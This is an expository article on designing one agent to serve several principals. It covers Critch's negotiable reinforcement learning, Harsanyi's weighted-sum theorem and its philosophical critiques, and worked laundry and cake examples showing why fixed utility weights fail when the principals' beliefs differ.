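# One agent for several principals: Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities and weights that follow each principal's beliefs

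## The problem of building one agent for several principals

When several people, companies or states build or buy one machine to act for all of them, they have to settle in advance whose wishes it will follow when it cannot follow everyone's. The parties are the *principals*, and whatever acts for them is the *agent*, which may be a robot, a piece of software or a corporation with a fixed mandate. Principals usually differ both in what they want and in what they expect to happen.

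The mathematician Andrew Critch gave the problem its present form in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). In one example, a couple buys a domestic robot, and the two owners give it conflicting commands. In the other, two nations, allies or adversaries, consider jointly deploying one extremely powerful AI system and must specify how far the principles of each will govern it. The second case has since moved closer to practical politics. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which nine founding states would jointly develop AI able to do nearly all economically useful work.

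Suppose the couple want the robot to serve them equally. It could obey the same number of commands from each, but then whoever gives the bigger commands gets more from it. It could take turns by the day, but that helps little if one owner's work all falls on a Monday. States tend to divide control by votes. In the Forethought proposal, the United States holds 52% of the votes, and major decisions need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Votes divide the right to decide, but they don't determine how much the finished system will favour each member in the many choices it makes between ballots.

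Critch began by giving each principal a weight, which multiplies that principal's interests in whatever the agent maximises. For two principals with utility functions $U^1$ and $U^2$ (numerical scorings of outcomes), the simplest version is the sum $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this sum for principals who share the same beliefs. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar sum to describe chatbots with several users, and left the weights to be set by someone outside the system. They tested 26 language models on conflicts such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue, and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable.

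### Origins and motive

Critch first posted his paper in January 2017, when he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He wrote of "players" rather than "principals", the term used in later work. That November, he and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reworked the argument with a stricter definition of optimality in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Desai, Critch and Russell then named the framework negotiable reinforcement learning (NRL) and built a small working agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. The main theorem is essentially the same in all three papers.

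The motive for building one agent for several principals was to prevent races. Parties who cannot agree on a joint system can each get their own. For a couple that could mean two robots working against each other, and for two states an arms race that leaves each less time to make its system safe. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) has since provided some evidence that separate agents get in each other's way, finding worse group outcomes with one agent per user than with one agent for everyone. Critch argued that whose values a shared system *ought* to serve matters only if both sides want to share, because otherwise nobody will build the system. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) described the goal as policies that each party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

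In an interview with Filan (2020) for the podcast AXRP, Critch explained why optimality matters. Each principal has an outside option, meaning what they expect to get if the deal falls through, and the other side may not know how good it is. If the proposed plan could be made better for one principal without making the other worse off, but isn't, it may fall just short of that principal's outside option, and the deal then collapses needlessly. Critch also thought it fairer to share powerful technology. He did not offer the resulting rule as a moral ideal, and told Filan that "a lot of bad outcomes" could follow from it.

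### Beliefs, expected utility and policies

Suppose the couple are called Alice and Bob, and their robot has one load of laundry to dry. It can hang the load on the line in the garden or use the tumble dryer. Both owners assign a utility of 10 to line-dried clothes, 6 to clothes from the dryer, and 0 to clothes soaked by rain. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 20%, and Bob thinks it is 50%.

*Expected utility* is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For Alice, the line has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is higher than the dryer's 6. For Bob, the line's expected utility is only 5. So Alice wants the line and Bob wants the dryer. They have the same utility function, so they disagree about which to use only because they disagree about the weather.

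Now let the robot look at the sky first. Alice and Bob agree that dark clouds appear on 80% of mornings before rain and on 20% of mornings before a dry day. Bayes' rule turns an old probability into a new one in the light of an observation: take the probability of rain and dark clouds together, and divide by the total probability of dark clouds. If the clouds are dark, Alice's new probability of rain is

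$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.5.$$

The same calculation takes Bob from 50% to 0.40/0.50, or 80%. They still disagree about the rain, but both now prefer the dryer.

The two denominators are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to dark clouds before anyone saw the sky, 0.32 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. Bob therefore predicted what the robot saw better than Alice did. If the sky had been clear, Alice would have predicted it better, with 0.68 against Bob's 0.50.

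A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. The laundry robot has four policies that involve no chance, and each owner can calculate the expected utility of each one before the robot looks up.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the line | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Always use the dryer | 6.00 | 6.00 |
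| Line if clear, dryer if dark | 8.32 | 7.00 |
| Dryer if clear, line if dark | 5.68 | 4.00 |

If Alice and Bob argued only about line versus dryer, they would miss the third policy, which both of them prefer to either.

### The decision problem as a POMDP

A robot that runs a house makes many decisions in a row and never sees everything that matters. The standard model of such a problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the environment is in a state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state, and then it acts. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action.

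Critch gave each principal a separate POMDP, which records how that principal thinks the world works and also what that principal wants. Together these make up the principal's *outlook*. For principal $j$ it is $D^j = (S^j, A, T^j, U^j, O, \Omega^j, n)$, with these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the laundry case | Same for all principals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S^j$ | Possible states of the environment | Rain on the way or not; condition of the load | No |
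| $A$ | Actions open to the agent | Line, dryer | Yes |
| $T^j$ | Probabilities of the first state, and of each next state given the present state and action | Alice's 20% for rain, Bob's 50% | No |
| $O$ | Observations the agent can receive | Dark sky, clear sky | Yes |
| $\Omega^j$ | Probability of each observation in each state | 80% for dark clouds before rain | No |
| $U^j$ | Utility of each whole sequence of states | 10, 6 or 0 | No |
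| $n$ | Number of steps | 1 | Yes |

Alice and Bob happen to agree on $\Omega^j$ and $U^j$, but in general they need not.

Two POMDPs with the same actions, observations and number of steps are *compatible*, which means that any policy for one is also a policy for the other, because a policy depends only on observations and past actions, not on states. Alice and Bob can therefore disagree about which states exist and still be served by the same robot. For example, Alice might allow for a hidden leak in the roof that Bob has never considered.

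Utility is defined over the whole sequence of states. Reinforcement learning usually adds up a reward for each step, but many ordinary wishes, such as having the good shirt dry at some point before Saturday, don't divide into per-step rewards. Critch's results hold whether or not utility is a sum of such rewards.

Write $h_i$ for the history at step $i$, that is, all observations up to and including that step and all earlier actions. Under policy $\pi$, principal $j$ gives a complete run of states $\bar s$, observations $\bar o$ and actions $\bar a$ the probability

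$$T^j(s_1) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \Omega^j(o_i \mid s_i) \times \pi(a_i \mid h_i) \times T^j(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i) \,\Big].$$

The first factor is the chance of the starting state. Each step contributes the chance of the observation, the chance that the policy picks the action, and the chance of the next state. The principals agree only on the chance of the action, $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$, because they all consider the same policy. Principal $j$'s expected utility from the policy, written $\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]$, is the average of $U^j$ over all possible runs, weighted by these probabilities.

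The principals compare policies using only their own beliefs, some of which may be badly wrong. The setup has no extra POMDP for the world as it really is.

### Pareto-optimality

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for some principal and worse for none. In symbols, following Critch and Russell, $\pi$ is Pareto-optimal if for every other policy $\pi'$ and every principal $j$,

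$$\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi'] > \mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}^\ell[U^\ell;\pi'] < \mathbb{E}^\ell[U^\ell;\pi] \text{ for some principal } \ell.$$

Each principal calculates expected utility using their own probabilities. The principals also compare policies *ex ante*, before the agent has observed or done anything. A principal can have good reason, given their beliefs, to approve a policy and still regret it later.

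In the laundry case, only the third policy in the table is Pareto-optimal. This is unusual, and it happens because Alice and Bob want the same thing. If the line had room for only one person's clothes, there would be many Pareto-optimal policies, some better for Alice and some better for Bob. Pareto-optimality rules out waste but doesn't require fairness. Critch noted that maximising one side's utility and disregarding the other's is also Pareto-optimal, though one would hardly expect two nations to agree to it.

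Critch's first paper and the one by Desai and colleagues use a weaker test than the one above, counting a policy as Pareto-optimal as long as no alternative is better for *both* principals. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and another is worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Bob. The first policy passes the weaker test, but it fails the stricter one because Bob could have two more units without Alice losing any. Under the stricter test, a policy devoted to Alice is Pareto-optimal only if it also does as much for Bob as it can without making her worse off.

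### Assumptions

Critch assumed that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy, meaning that each knows what it is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. So neither can add anything to the policy without the other knowing.

He also assumed that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs when they create the agent, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. Bob's 50% is evidence for Alice. If she suspects that he has heard a forecast, she should raise her own 20%. The assumption is that they have finished making such adjustments, so each knows what the other thinks and neither wants to revise further. Real people may rarely reach that point. Critch told Filan that in his experience a longer conversation always turns up some confusion or missing information behind a lasting disagreement.

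The model takes the principals' beliefs and utility functions as given, so the agent does not have to learn them or handle lies about them. It also assumes that the principals do nothing further once the agent starts, and that the agent is separate from its environment. Critch considered this last assumption highly inappropriate for a machine that others might copy or simulate.

The agent itself has a perfect memory, so its action at any step can depend on everything it has observed and done. It can also randomise between policies at the start. Before its first observation it may in effect toss a weighted coin, adopt policy $\pi$ with probability $p$ and policy $\pi'$ otherwise, and keep to the result for good. Each principal's expected utility from the mixture is then

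$$p\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi'].$$

The principals may disagree about the weather, but they must all assign the coin the same probability $p$. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives each an expected utility of 5, and other values of $p$ give the other points on the line segment between the two policies. If we plot the expected utilities of all available policies, with Alice's on one axis and Bob's on the other, randomising fills in any gaps or dents. The resulting shape is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The link between Pareto-optimal policies and weights depends on this convexity.

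## Harsanyi's theorem and the fixed weighted sum

Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have held that the good of a group is the sum of what is good for its members. For a long time they gave no reason for adding the members' interests rather than combining them in some other way. Harsanyi offered one in 1955, and his argument also supports the weighted sum that Critch first considered for a shared machine.

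### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices among *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an 80% chance of line-dried clothes and a 20% chance of soaked ones. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks them by expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

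- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Independence*: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after we add the same chance of a third lottery to both.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

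Utilities come from such preferences. Suppose Alice is indifferent between the dryer and a gamble with a 60% chance of line-dried clothes and a 40% chance of soaked ones. On a scale where soaked clothes are worth 0 and line-dried clothes 10, the dryer is worth 6 to her.

Now suppose that every member of a group satisfies the axioms, that the group as a whole has preferences over the same lotteries and these satisfy the axioms too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then, in the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give, the group's utility function $V$ is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant:

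$$V = w^1U^1 + w^2U^2 + \dots + w^nU^n + b.$$

The constant $b$ adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice.

Economists call the condition that links the group to its members *Pareto indifference*. It leaves the signs of the weights open. A group that ranked all lotteries in exactly the reverse of Alice's order would satisfy it, with a weight of −1 on Alice and 0 on everyone else. Stronger conditions rule this out, as Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out:

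| Condition | What it requires of the group | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Indifference whenever every member is indifferent | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Ranking a lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and a strict preference if at least one member has one | Positive |

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi assumed only Pareto indifference in the main text of his 1955 paper and suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. His proof also relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and other proofs don't need the assumption.

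The weights are not always unique. Suppose a lodger, Carol, moves in with Alice and Bob, and her utility is always the sum of theirs. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 then give the same total as weights of 2, 2 and 0, or 3, 3 and −1. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a similar example to show that negative weights can appear even when the group satisfies Strong Pareto. If, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference, the weights are unique except that we can multiply all of them by the same number.

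### A proof for two people

We can plot each lottery as a point $(x, y)$, where $x$ is Alice's expected utility and $y$ is Bob's. Randomising between lotteries makes the set of attainable points convex, as it does with policies.

By Pareto indifference, two lotteries at the same point have the same group utility, so we can write that utility as $V(x, y)$. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility. For any two points $P$ and $Q$ and any probability $p$, therefore,

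$$V(pP + (1-p)Q) = pV(P) + (1-p)V(Q).$$

So $V$ changes at a constant rate along every straight line. Its graph therefore lies in a plane, and its formula is $w^1x + w^2y + b$. This is Harsanyi's theorem for two people. If the shape contains two points that differ only in Alice's utility, Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer the one where her utility is higher, so $w^1$ is positive. The same goes for Bob and $w^2$.

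Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case without geometry. Their main step, which explains where the addition comes from, compares two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, both people get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Alice gets a treat on heads and only Bob gets one on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of a treat either way, so the group must be indifferent between the two tosses. If we count "no treats" as zero, the value of treating both therefore equals the value of treating Alice alone plus the value of treating Bob alone.

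Someone who cares about equality may well reject this step, because the first toss always leaves Alice and Bob equal and the second never does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions for lotteries.

A couple who want a robot can derive the weights from fewer assumptions. They need to assume only that they want a Pareto-optimal policy and that the robot can randomise, not that their household has preferences of its own. Critch's proof for this case uses the same picture, with policies in place of lotteries.

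Take any Pareto-optimal point $P$. By definition, the quadrant above and to the right of $P$ contains no attainable point except $P$ itself. The attainable shape and the quadrant are both convex, and a straight line through $P$ separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, since it would then cut into the quadrant. We can therefore write it as

$$w^1x + w^2y = c,$$

where neither weight is negative. Every attainable point lies on the line or below it, so none has a larger weighted sum than $P$. The slope of the line is $-w^1/w^2$, which gives the ratio of the weights. A steep line means a large weight on Alice and a shallow one a large weight on Bob.

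Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better for one owner and no worse for the other would have a larger sum. If Bob's weight is zero, some of the maximising policies may be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

### Three ways to dry the laundry

Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the day will be dry. The line has room for only one person's clothes, and the robot has time for only one job. It can hang Alice's clothes, hang Bob's, or put everything in the dryer. As before, line-dried clothes are worth 10 to their owner, clothes from the dryer are worth 6, and clothes that stay wet are worth 0. With Alice's utility listed first, the three options are the points (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6).

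| Weights on Alice and Bob | Hang Alice's clothes | Hang Bob's clothes | Dryer for both | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Hang Bob's |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Dryer |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Hang Alice's |

The upper-right edge of the attainable shape runs from (10, 0) to (6, 6) with a slope of −3/2, and from there to (0, 10) with a slope of −2/3. A line with any slope between these two can touch the corner at (6, 6) without crossing the shape, so the dryer is best whenever Alice's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

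When Alice's weight is exactly 0.6, the dryer and hanging Alice's clothes both score 6, and so does every random choice between them. The weights then don't determine which policy to choose from a range that runs from one worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob to one worth 6 to each. Critch noted that principals who want a particular point on a straight edge like this need more than weights. He suggested adjusting the utility functions very slightly to make the edge curved.

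A fair coin toss between hanging Alice's clothes and hanging Bob's is worth 5 to each of them, and both prefer the dryer. If the dryer breaks, the toss becomes Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, it scores 5, the same as hanging one person's clothes without a toss, but many people would think the toss fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, since a group that strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results violates the independence axiom. The objection is weaker against the argument about the robot, which does not assume that the household satisfies the axioms. Alice and Bob can choose the toss because they find it fair, and their choice still maximises the equally weighted sum.

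### What the weights mean

The weights set an exchange rate between the two utility scales. With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, the robot will give up one unit of Alice's utility only if Bob gains at least 7/3 units. The weights aren't shares of the benefit. In the laundry example, Bob gets nothing with a weight of 0.3, and raising Alice's weight from 0.45 to 0.55 makes no difference to either of them.

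The weights also don't measure each person's importance, at least until someone has fixed the utility scales. The numbers 0 and 10 for wet and line-dried clothes were arbitrary, and Bob could have used 0 and 100 instead. His preferences would be the same, but the utilities of the three options would be (10, 0), (0, 100) and (6, 60). With equal weights, the options score 5, 50 and 33, so the robot hangs Bob's clothes. For the robot to choose the dryer again, Alice and Bob must divide Bob's weight by 10.

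The same holds for any change of scale. If we replace $U^2$ by $aU^2 + c$, with $a$ positive, and the weight $w^2$ by $w^2/a$, the robot makes the same choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can even build the weights into the scales, so that the robot adds two utilities without weighting them. Saying that "Alice has a weight of 0.7" therefore means little unless we also specify both utility scales.

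One way to fix the scales is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, as Dietrich (2021) does in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. But the result depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose Bob's list also includes a house fire, which he rates at −90 on his original scale. After rescaling, the difference in his utility between wet and line-dried clothes shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and equal weights now favour Alice on laundry days. Principals who want to treat each other equally therefore have to agree on the scales as well as the weights.

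Some philosophers have asked whether Harsanyi's theorem involves comparing how well off different people are. Harsanyi thought that someone who accepts its premises must act *as if* such comparisons made sense, even if they do not. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that the theorem neither assumes such comparisons nor implies them. Either way, the owners of a shared robot can treat the weights as terms of a deal and agree on 0.7 and 0.3 without any view about who enjoys dry clothes more.

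### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi believed he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Greaves reports that the economist Paul Samuelson agreed and called Harsanyi's results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism".

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but not its utilitarian interpretation. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how someone ranks lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the theorem does not link the two. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

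Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Suppose Alice and Bob could have five units of well-being each, or Alice could have ten and Bob none. The total is ten either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the sum of the utilities is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A group that weights their utilities equally prefers the first, because it gives priority to the worse off. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*, a rival to utilitarianism.

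John Weymark developed the critique in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, which first appeared in 1991. He argued that even the addition has no ethical significance, because expected utility is only one way to put numbers on a ranking. Suppose we replace each expected utility, including the group's, by its exponential. Preferred lotteries still get larger numbers, so nobody's preferences have changed. Leaving out the constant, however, the formula for the group becomes

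$$e^{w^1x + w^2y} = (e^x)^{w^1}(e^y)^{w^2},$$

and the group now appears to multiply where it used to add.

Fleurbaey and Mongin replied to both critics by giving the theorem the independent notion of well-being that Sen had found missing. They imagined a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and extends this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, she ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin proved that, if people's well-being varies independently enough, this sum can rank riskless outcomes the same way as total well-being only if each person's utility is a linear function of their well-being. Any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being too. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and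 Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view.

The square-root example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Alice gets ten units of well-being and Bob none, or the reverse. The total is ten either way, so the utilitarian is indifferent between the toss and five units each for certain. But Alice and Bob both prefer the certain five, which gives each a utility of about 2.2, against an expected 1.6 from the toss. So the utilitarian violates Strong Pareto. To escape this conclusion, she would have to reject Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin treat doubts about those conditions as the serious objection.

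Greaves thinks the disagreement is mostly about words. Saying that one box is twice the size of another could refer to height or volume, and she argues that "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory. People could judge that Alice was better off in one situation than in another, but "twice as well off" had no definite meaning. One could measure her well-being by counting the smallest differences in pleasure she can notice, or by looking at the risks she should accept for her own good. If neither measure was the true one, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the second, and Greaves calls the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had raised. He still found their defence of Harsanyi inadequate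 on normative grounds.

Sen was right that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism without a further premise about well-being. But Fleurbaey and Mongin show that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries has little basis for rejecting his conclusion. Alice and Bob don't need to settle this question when they buy their robot. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, and maximizing the weighted sum gives them one whether or not the sum measures their well-being.

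### From the theorem to an agent with shared beliefs

In Harsanyi's theorem, each lottery has the same probabilities for everyone. Alice and Bob may differ over how much they would like an 80% chance of line-dried clothes, but the 80% is part of the lottery's definition. Dietrich treats this framework as the special case with only one possible state of the world, which leaves no room for differing beliefs. If Alice and Bob disagree about the chance of rain, drying clothes on the line is a different lottery for each of them.

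Suppose instead that they agree about everything in the POMDP except their utility functions. Both then calculate expectations with the same probabilities, and we can drop the superscript from $\mathbb{E}$:

$$w^1\,\mathbb{E}[U^1;\pi] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}[U^2;\pi] = \mathbb{E}[\,w^1U^1 + w^2U^2;\pi\,].$$

Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the left side for some pair of weights. The right side is the expected utility of a single imaginary owner whose utility function is the weighted sum. So an engineer can replace the two owners with this one and solve an ordinary POMDP. If each owner's utility is the sum of that owner's rewards over time, with $r^1$ and $r^2$ the rewards at each step, the robot can compute $w^1r^1 + w^2r^2$ at each step and learn to maximise the total. Critch observed that existing methods for reinforcement learning with several objectives combined them linearly, as here.

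The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the same design to an AI that serves many people at once. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The AI multiplies each person's utility by a fixed number and maximises the expected sum. Small departures from the Pareto conditions change this design only slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if the conditions hold only to within some tolerance, the group's utility function is within half that tolerance of a weighted sum.

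The weights also stay fixed as the robot learns. Suppose Bob now shares Alice's 20% for rain. Both then give dark clouds her earlier probability of 0.32, so the total score of any policy is

$$0.32 \times (\text{weighted sum if dark}) + 0.68 \times (\text{weighted sum if clear}).$$

The robot can maximise the total by maximising each weighted sum separately. After it sees the sky, it updates the chance of rain and applies the same weights.

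Suppose those weights are 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob. If the sky is clear, the chance of rain falls to about 6%, and the robot hangs Alice's clothes because that scores about 6.6, compared with 6 for the dryer. If the sky is dark, the chance of rain rises to 50%, hanging her clothes scores only 3.5, and the robot uses the dryer. This method depends on both owners giving dark clouds the same probability, 0.32, so that both owners' utilities are multiplied by 0.32 when the sky is dark and by 0.68 when it is clear. If Bob gives dark clouds a probability of 0.50 instead, there is no common factor, and a robot with fixed weights can miss policies that both owners would prefer.

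## Why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ

The laundry robot could keep its weights fixed because both owners gave dark clouds the same probability. Critch and Russell used an example about sharing a cake to show what happens when owners disagree about what the robot will see.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot can give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it evenly between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half a cake and 0 to none. Both therefore prefer an even split, with a utility of 20, to a fair coin toss for the whole cake, with an expected utility of 15.

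Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is. In Critch's earlier version, they disagree about the robot's sensors, which may show the cake with a red or a green tint. The calculation is the same because a policy can depend only on what the robot observes.

The robot sees the cake before it acts, so a policy specifies one action for a red cake and one for a green cake. Nine policies involve no randomness. Each cell below gives Alice's expected utility and then Bob's, calculated using their own beliefs.

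| | If green, all to Alice | If green, split | If green, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If red, all to Alice** | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| **If red, split** | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| **If red, all to Bob** | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

The policy in the top right corner gives Alice the cake if it is red and Bob the cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from it, and Bob expects the same. Both therefore prefer it to always splitting the cake, which is worth 20 to each. In effect, they bet the cake on its colour, and each expects to win.

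The bet is also Pareto-optimal because it maximises the sum of the two expected utilities. That sum is 54, higher than in any other cell, and randomising between cells cannot raise it.

Alice and Bob both gain from the bet only because they disagree so strongly. If both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each. If each were 60% sure of their own colour, it would be worth 18 to each, still less than the even split. Both prefer the bet to the even split only when each is more than two-thirds sure.

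### No fixed weight produces the bet

Suppose the robot follows the *fixed-weight rule*. After every observation, it maximises the same weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated from that owner's beliefs and what the robot has seen so far. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, the robot sees the colour $o$ and chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r\,\mathbb{E}^1[U^1 \mid o, a] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}^2[U^2 \mid o, a].$$

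Once the robot has seen the cake, Alice and Bob no longer disagree about its colour. Whether the cake is red or green, giving everything to Alice scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Unless two actions tie for best, the robot therefore does the same thing for either colour. Its policy then lies on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, which does not include the bet.

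Ties need more care, because the robot could let the colour decide between two equally good actions. Critch and Russell's proof therefore goes through every value of $r$:

| Alice's weight $r$ | What the robot does | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives everything to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits or gives everything to Bob | At most 20 | At most 30 |
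| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits or gives everything to Alice | At most 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives everything to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When $r$ is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20, while giving it all to Alice scores 10. The robot may choose either of the best two actions, or randomise between them in a way that depends on the colour. Let $q(o)$ be the probability that it gives everything to Bob after seeing colour $o$. Alice's expected utility is then

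$$20\,[\,1 - 0.9\,q(\text{red}) - 0.1\,q(\text{green})\,].$$

This is at most 20, so Alice gets less than 27. It equals 20 only when $q$ is 0 for both colours, which means the robot always splits the cake. (Both published versions of the proof say that equality holds when $q$ is 1, but Alice would then get nothing. The error doesn't affect the conclusion.) The argument for $r = 2/3$ is the same with the owners' roles reversed, so under every fixed weight at least one owner does worse than under the bet.

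A robot with $r = 1/3$ might break its ties well by chance. If it splits the cake when it is red and gives Bob the whole cake when it is green, the owners expect 18 and 29, which is Pareto-optimal. But the rule equally allows the robot to give Bob the whole cake when it is red and split it when it is green, and then they expect only 2 and 21.

Owners who want equal treatment would probably choose $r = 1/2$. The robot then always splits the cake, and each owner expects 7 units less than they would from the bet.

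Equal weights fail here only because the robot applies them again after it has seen the colour. If it applies them to whole policies before it sees anything, the bet scores 27 and the even split 20, so it chooses the bet. The two methods lead to the same choices when the owners share the same beliefs. When their beliefs differ, the robot can carry out the bet only by giving more weight to whoever better predicted what it saw.

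### Pooling the beliefs first

Before the robot acts, an engineer might try to settle the disagreement by combining the owners' beliefs into one probability. The plain average of Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% is a 50% chance of red, and an engineer who trusted Alice more could choose a higher number.

Let $p$ be the pooled probability of red, and suppose the robot maximises the expected value of $rU^1 + (1-r)U^2$ according to $p$. The bet then scores

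$$30\,[\,pr + (1-p)(1-r)\,].$$

Always giving the cake to Alice scores $30r$, and always giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. The bet's score is an average of these two, with weights $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the score of the better policy.

If $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the bet can score as high as the better of the two policies only when both policies score the same, which happens at $r = 1/2$. The bet then scores 15, but splitting the cake scores 20. So the robot never chooses the bet. For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, the bet scores 22.2 and beats the even split, but always giving the cake to Alice scores 24.

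The only exception is a robot that is certain of the colour. If $p = 1$, the robot's plan for a green cake doesn't affect its score, so the bet scores the same as always giving the cake to Alice. But $p$ can't be 1 here, because it is an average of 90% and 10%.

The argument holds however the robot combines the owners' utilities. Any group utility function assigns a number to each of the three outcomes, and the bet's score is an average of two of those numbers. So a robot with one belief about the colour and one utility function for outcomes can never rank the bet above both the policy that always favours one owner and the policy that always favours the other.

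The pooling robot splits the cake, which is what Alice and Bob would both want if they had talked and come to believe that red and green were equally likely. But neither of them holds that belief, and both would rather have the bet.

### The impossibility theorems

Economists had found a general form of this problem long before anyone applied it to robots. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could form its beliefs and its values separately and then maximise expected utility, as an individual does. They assumed that:

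- the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs;
- the group's values depend only on its members' values;
- when all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the group's decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

They proved that any procedure that meets these conditions must take the group's beliefs from a single member, whom economists call a dictator. Even that is not always enough, because the robot still splits the cake if it adopts Alice's 90% and gives both owners equal weight.

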